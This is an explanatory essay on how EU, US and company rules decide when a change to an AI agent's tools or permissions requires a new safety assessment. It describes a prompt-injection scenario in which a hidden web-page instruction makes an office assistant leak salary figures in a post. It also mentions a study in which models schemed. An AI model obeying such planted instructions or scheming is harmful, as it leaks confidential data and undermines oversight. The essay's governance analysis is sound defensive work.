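A series of changes that each seem minor can also make a safety case out of date. Suppose a company accepts any change that raises the rate of serious errors by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. Five such changes could raise the rate from 1% to 6%, even though each one met the standard. The company can prevent this by also comparing each version with the last fully reviewed version.

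But comparing error rates may not reveal a dangerous combination of changes. In January, the company lets the assistant post announcements that an employee has approved. In March, it lets the assistant read public web pages so it can mention local events. In May, the company drops the approval step for posts about opening hours because reviewers have never found a mistake in one.

The May change completes Willison's lethal trifecta, although it adds no tools and seems to affect only the most harmless posts. The assistant can now read private files, take in text written by strangers and publish without review. An attacker could hide instructions on a web page telling the assistant to put salary figures in a post labelled as opening hours. The reviewers' perfect record would be poor evidence that the assistant is safe from this attack if no such page had appeared while they were checking. To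 see the danger, someone has to rewrite the safety case for the assistant as it is in May, considering all its tools and permissions together.

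## What do laws and company policies require after a change of tools?

The law may require someone to reassess the office assistant after such changes, depending mainly on who made the changes and what the assistant is for. The European Union has one set of rules for the developers of the most advanced models and another for organizations that build or use AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring. US state laws leave more of the decision to developers, whose safety policies differ on whether a new tool is a reason to test again.

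### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The Act is vague about how developers should do this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice with more detailed commitments. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the work on the code's safety chapter said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these obligations.

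The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which is the text of the Code, says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

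The Code treats versions of a model with different tools as versions of the same model. A risk assessment generally has to cover all the versions that together create the risk, so testing only a version without tools isn't enough.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. Measure 1.2 lists time, training compute, user access and affordances only as examples of how to define these points, so a developer could schedule its lighter tests by date alone and not run one when a model gains a tool. The developer must justify its choice in a safety framework, which it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

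In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces any that aren't. It does this before release and explains the result in a model report. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The measure's examples include a material change in the model's affordances through "access to additional tools". If the developer makes such a change deliberately and puts it on the market, it must complete a new assessment and update the report beforehand. After other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so.

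For example, a developer may have accepted the risk of cyberattacks because its model failed to carry out any serious attack when tested with a shell but no internet connection. If the developer wants to sell a version with a browser, those tests no longer justify accepting the risk, and it has to reassess the risk before release. It can keep any earlier results that a browser doesn't affect, because the Code doesn't require developers to repeat work that is still appropriate.

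Appendix 3.2 should make such surprises rarer by requiring developers to test a model with a harness and tools equivalent to those they expect it to have in use. These include integrations that a developer is planning or considering, and those it knows people already use with similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model. For example, a developer testing a model in the spring should include a browser if it hopes to add one in the autumn.

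Developers can also write their own triggers for updating the model report. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, much like METR's list of assumptions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a developer writes that its conclusion fails if the model gets unrestricted internet access, for example, giving the model that access would be grounds for an update.

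### What counts as a material change?

The Code's glossary doesn't define "materially", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change of tools is material. Adding a second search engine probably changes little. Giving a model its first shell lets it run any program on the machine. A tool for ordering laboratory supplies is harder to classify, because it wouldn't teach the model any biology but could remove an obstacle for a user who already had dangerous instructions.

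Several small changes can add up to a material one, because the test is whether the justification still holds, not whether the latest version is much riskier than the one before. For their most capable models, developers must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. The Code omits the word "materially" here, so on a literal reading, adding one tool is enough to lose the exemption.

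A developer can still skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the version with the new tool is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference version that meets the Code's conditions. To use the second exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no difference in affordances that would materially raise the risk. The new version must also score no higher than the reference version on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This resembles an equivalence test, but the Code doesn't set the size of the margin or the number of runs, and requires only a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty.

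Outsiders have limited means of checking these judgements. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025), developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must do so in advance, and they have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes similar discretion in assessments of biological risk. Developers have mostly evaluated the versions of models they release to the general public, and have evaluated other arrangements, such as special access for trusted users, less consistently. A change in who can use a model, and with which safeguards, may therefore get less scrutiny than a new model.

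The AI Office can demand more information than the public sees. It gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

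### When a customer adds the tool

The Code applies to the model's developer, not to the company that connects the model to a website. But the developer must consider what other software people may foreseeably integrate its model into, and a material change in these integrations is another ground for updating the report. One company's posting tool wouldn't require the developer to reassess the model, but it might have to if thousands of customers began connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

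The company also does not become responsible for the model itself, because adding a posting tool requires no training. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The company's other duties under the Act depend mostly on what it uses the assistant for. The Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by using a general-purpose tool for one of these purposes, or by creating an agent to sift CVs. A provider must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, carry out or obtain a conformity assessment (a check that the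 system meets the Act's requirements) and register the system.

Writing announcements isn't a high-risk use, so adding the posting tool wouldn't trigger these duties. Data protection law would still apply to any salary figures the assistant leaked. If the company had the assistant rank job applicants, the company would take on all of a provider's duties, even without new tools. The high-risk rules can therefore apply when only an agent's purpose changes, but not when a new tool makes it more dangerous.

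An agent can also make the two kinds of change hard to tell apart. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, considers a general-purpose assistant whose provider adds planning and outside tools. Once a company connects it to internal systems, the agent may start contributing to a high-risk purpose, such as evaluating employees, although nobody deployed it for that. CERRE argues that the Act's rule on changed purposes doesn't suit this case because it assumes someone deliberately chose the new purpose.

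According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat connected AI systems as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The same principle applies to agents that coordinate linked actions. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by dividing a hiring system into harmless-looking parts, and it fits Spera's theorem that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. The principle doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent takes on a high-risk purpose by itself.

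Enforcement is also divided. Mondaq reports that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the systems their own developers build on them, while national authorities supervise most other systems. If OpenAI adds a tool to ChatGPT, the AI Office is responsible. If a company adds one to an office assistant built on another developer's model, a national authority would normally be responsible, and it may know much less about the model than the AI Office does.

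### Substantial modification

The AI Act has a separate test, called substantial modification, for systems that are already high-risk. A change after release meets this test if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and a customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

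CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification. It is less clear whether other changes would count. For example, the department might use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code, or the vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one that makes quite different predictions.

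The exception for planned changes gives providers a reason to consider future tools in their first assessment. A provider that expects to add video analysis can assess it at the start, so that adding it later needn't count as a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define their first assessment. A broad one takes more work at first but avoids later reassessments.

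Even a planned change can cause harm in some settings. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk. The second uses this estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set the threshold for warnings about patients' condition after surgery. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second and third systems now receive numbers unlike those in their validation data, so they may perform worse although nobody has changed them. The risk to patients has changed, even though there may not have been a substantial modification to any single system.

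These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

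The table shows how the two sets of EU rules would apply to four changes once all of these duties are in force.

| Change | Model's developer, under the Code | Company using the model, under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds a shell into its own product | Full assessment and updated report before release, if the change is material | No new duty unless it uses the product for a high-risk purpose |
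| The company adds a posting tool to the office assistant | No new duty | No new duty |
| The company adds video analysis to hiring software it bought | No new duty | Probably a new conformity assessment, with the company as provider |
| The company has the assistant rank job applicants, with no new tool | No new duty | Becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

### Plans approved in advance

US medical device regulators have a more developed system for planned changes. Congress authorized it in 2022, and in December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on how to use it for AI software. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA approves both the device and the plan, the maker can later make the planned changes without applying again.

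Take software that looks for tumours on lung scans, whose maker expects to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** the data and retraining method it will use, the tests and pass marks for the new version, and the way it will deliver the update and inform users.
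- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, including the combined effect of several changes.

If the retrained software fails a test, the maker can't release it under the plan. The ordinary rules apply to changes outside the plan, so the maker has to apply again for any that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too. The FDA expects planned changes to keep the device within its original intended use, and recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

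A similar plan for the office assistant could allow a tool that posts approved text to one website, provided that reviewers first catch a set percentage of planted confidential figures. It couldn't allow "any useful tool", because nobody could say in advance what to test. Such a plan suits changes that a company can describe precisely, but would help less with an agent that writes its own scripts.

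The EU's exception for planned changes is similar to the FDA's, but outside review is less certain. The FDA examines the plan before the maker can rely on it, while the provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU can often carry out the conformity assessment itself. Such a provider could define the planned changes broadly, and no regulator would have to approve the list before release.

### What companies promise

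Developers have also written reassessment rules into their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025. The table compares three of the policy versions that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed in November 2025. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its own. The table therefore shows different ways to write a trigger for reassessment, not the companies' latest commitments.

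| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | How a new tool could count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an agent that substantially advances the frontier, or a significant change in deployment that makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable | Directly, as a significant new feature |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A notably more capable model, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation | Indirectly, as part of better elicitation |
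| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Only if it has one of these effects |

OpenAI's wording is closest to the Code's because it covers changes in how people can use an existing model. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted a model as "notably more capable" if automated tests showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times as much effective training compute. Those tests could detect the effect of a tool that makes a model better at programming, but would probably miss that of a posting tool, which gives an agent a new way to do harm without raising its scores.

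Google DeepMind's policy partly makes up for its narrower trigger by asking evaluators to test models with suitable scaffolding and other additions. If the first assessment already included a tool, there is less reason to repeat the assessment when customers get the tool. This works only if the evaluators anticipated the tool, and the earlier result would still be little evidence of how often the agent misbehaves with it.

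### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was a new combination of tools that received its own assessment. It combined the abilities of two earlier OpenAI products, Operator and deep research. Operator clicked through websites in a remote browser, while deep research searched many sources and wrote reports. ChatGPT agent also added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as email. OpenAI published a separate system card for it, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.

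OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety policy, so it activated stricter safeguards. A system reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described its decision as precautionary. It had not given this rating to o3, its leading reasoning model released three months earlier.

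This shows that a developer can tighten safeguards before its tests prove that a new configuration is dangerous. It isn't clear that the tools alone raised the risk, because OpenAI had also trained a new model for the agent. OpenAI also launched the agent without ChatGPT's memory, so that attackers couldn't use hidden instructions on a web page to trick the agent into revealing what ChatGPT remembered about the user.

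### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define this phrase or state that a new tool is enough. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial, so a new tool counts if their own criteria include it.

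California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework it has published. This makes the framework's criteria enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to write narrow ones. A company that commits to reporting every new tool can be fined for failing to report one, whereas a company whose criteria mention only retraining can add tools without that risk. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely.

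### How broad should the triggers be?

A broad trigger would require a new assessment after any change to an agent's tools or permissions. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict which changes matter, since such predictions can be badly wrong. For example, removing a single tool nearly eliminated scheming in one configuration that Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested. A developer judging that tool by its description might well have called it immaterial. Developers also have a commercial reason to call a change immaterial, because a new assessment delays the product.

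The burden of a broad trigger depends on how much work each assessment involves. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and test methods. A developer that changed its tools every week and spent four weeks on each assessment would have four assessments running at any time, and every change would reach users four weeks late. Developers might save up changes and release them together, which would make it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

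This would be even harder for smaller organizations. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The warning is plausible for a business that only wants its staff to use AI to summarize documents, though it also suits the interests of companies that sell such AI. It is much weaker for the few developers that must follow the Code's safety chapter, because they have large testing teams and their models could do far more damage.

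Developers can avoid much of this cost without relying on their own judgement after every change. They can test a model at the start with all the tools they plan to offer, as Appendix 3.2 requires, and list in the model report the kinds of access that the tests did not cover. They could then add a tested tool after only a lighter check of the agent's behaviour, but a tool that gave the model untested access would require a full assessment before release. An outside reviewer could approve the list in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. This approach would still fail if the developer misunderstood what a tool let the model access, as OpenAI did with its package service.

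A trigger that counted only tools would also miss important changes. In May, the company exposed the assistant to a new attack without adding a tool, when it stopped requiring approval for posts about opening hours. For a model with systemic risk, the Code's list of affordances would cover such a change because it includes the level of human oversight as well as access to tools. The company could use the same list in its own rules, so that removing a reviewer prompts as much scrutiny as adding a tool.
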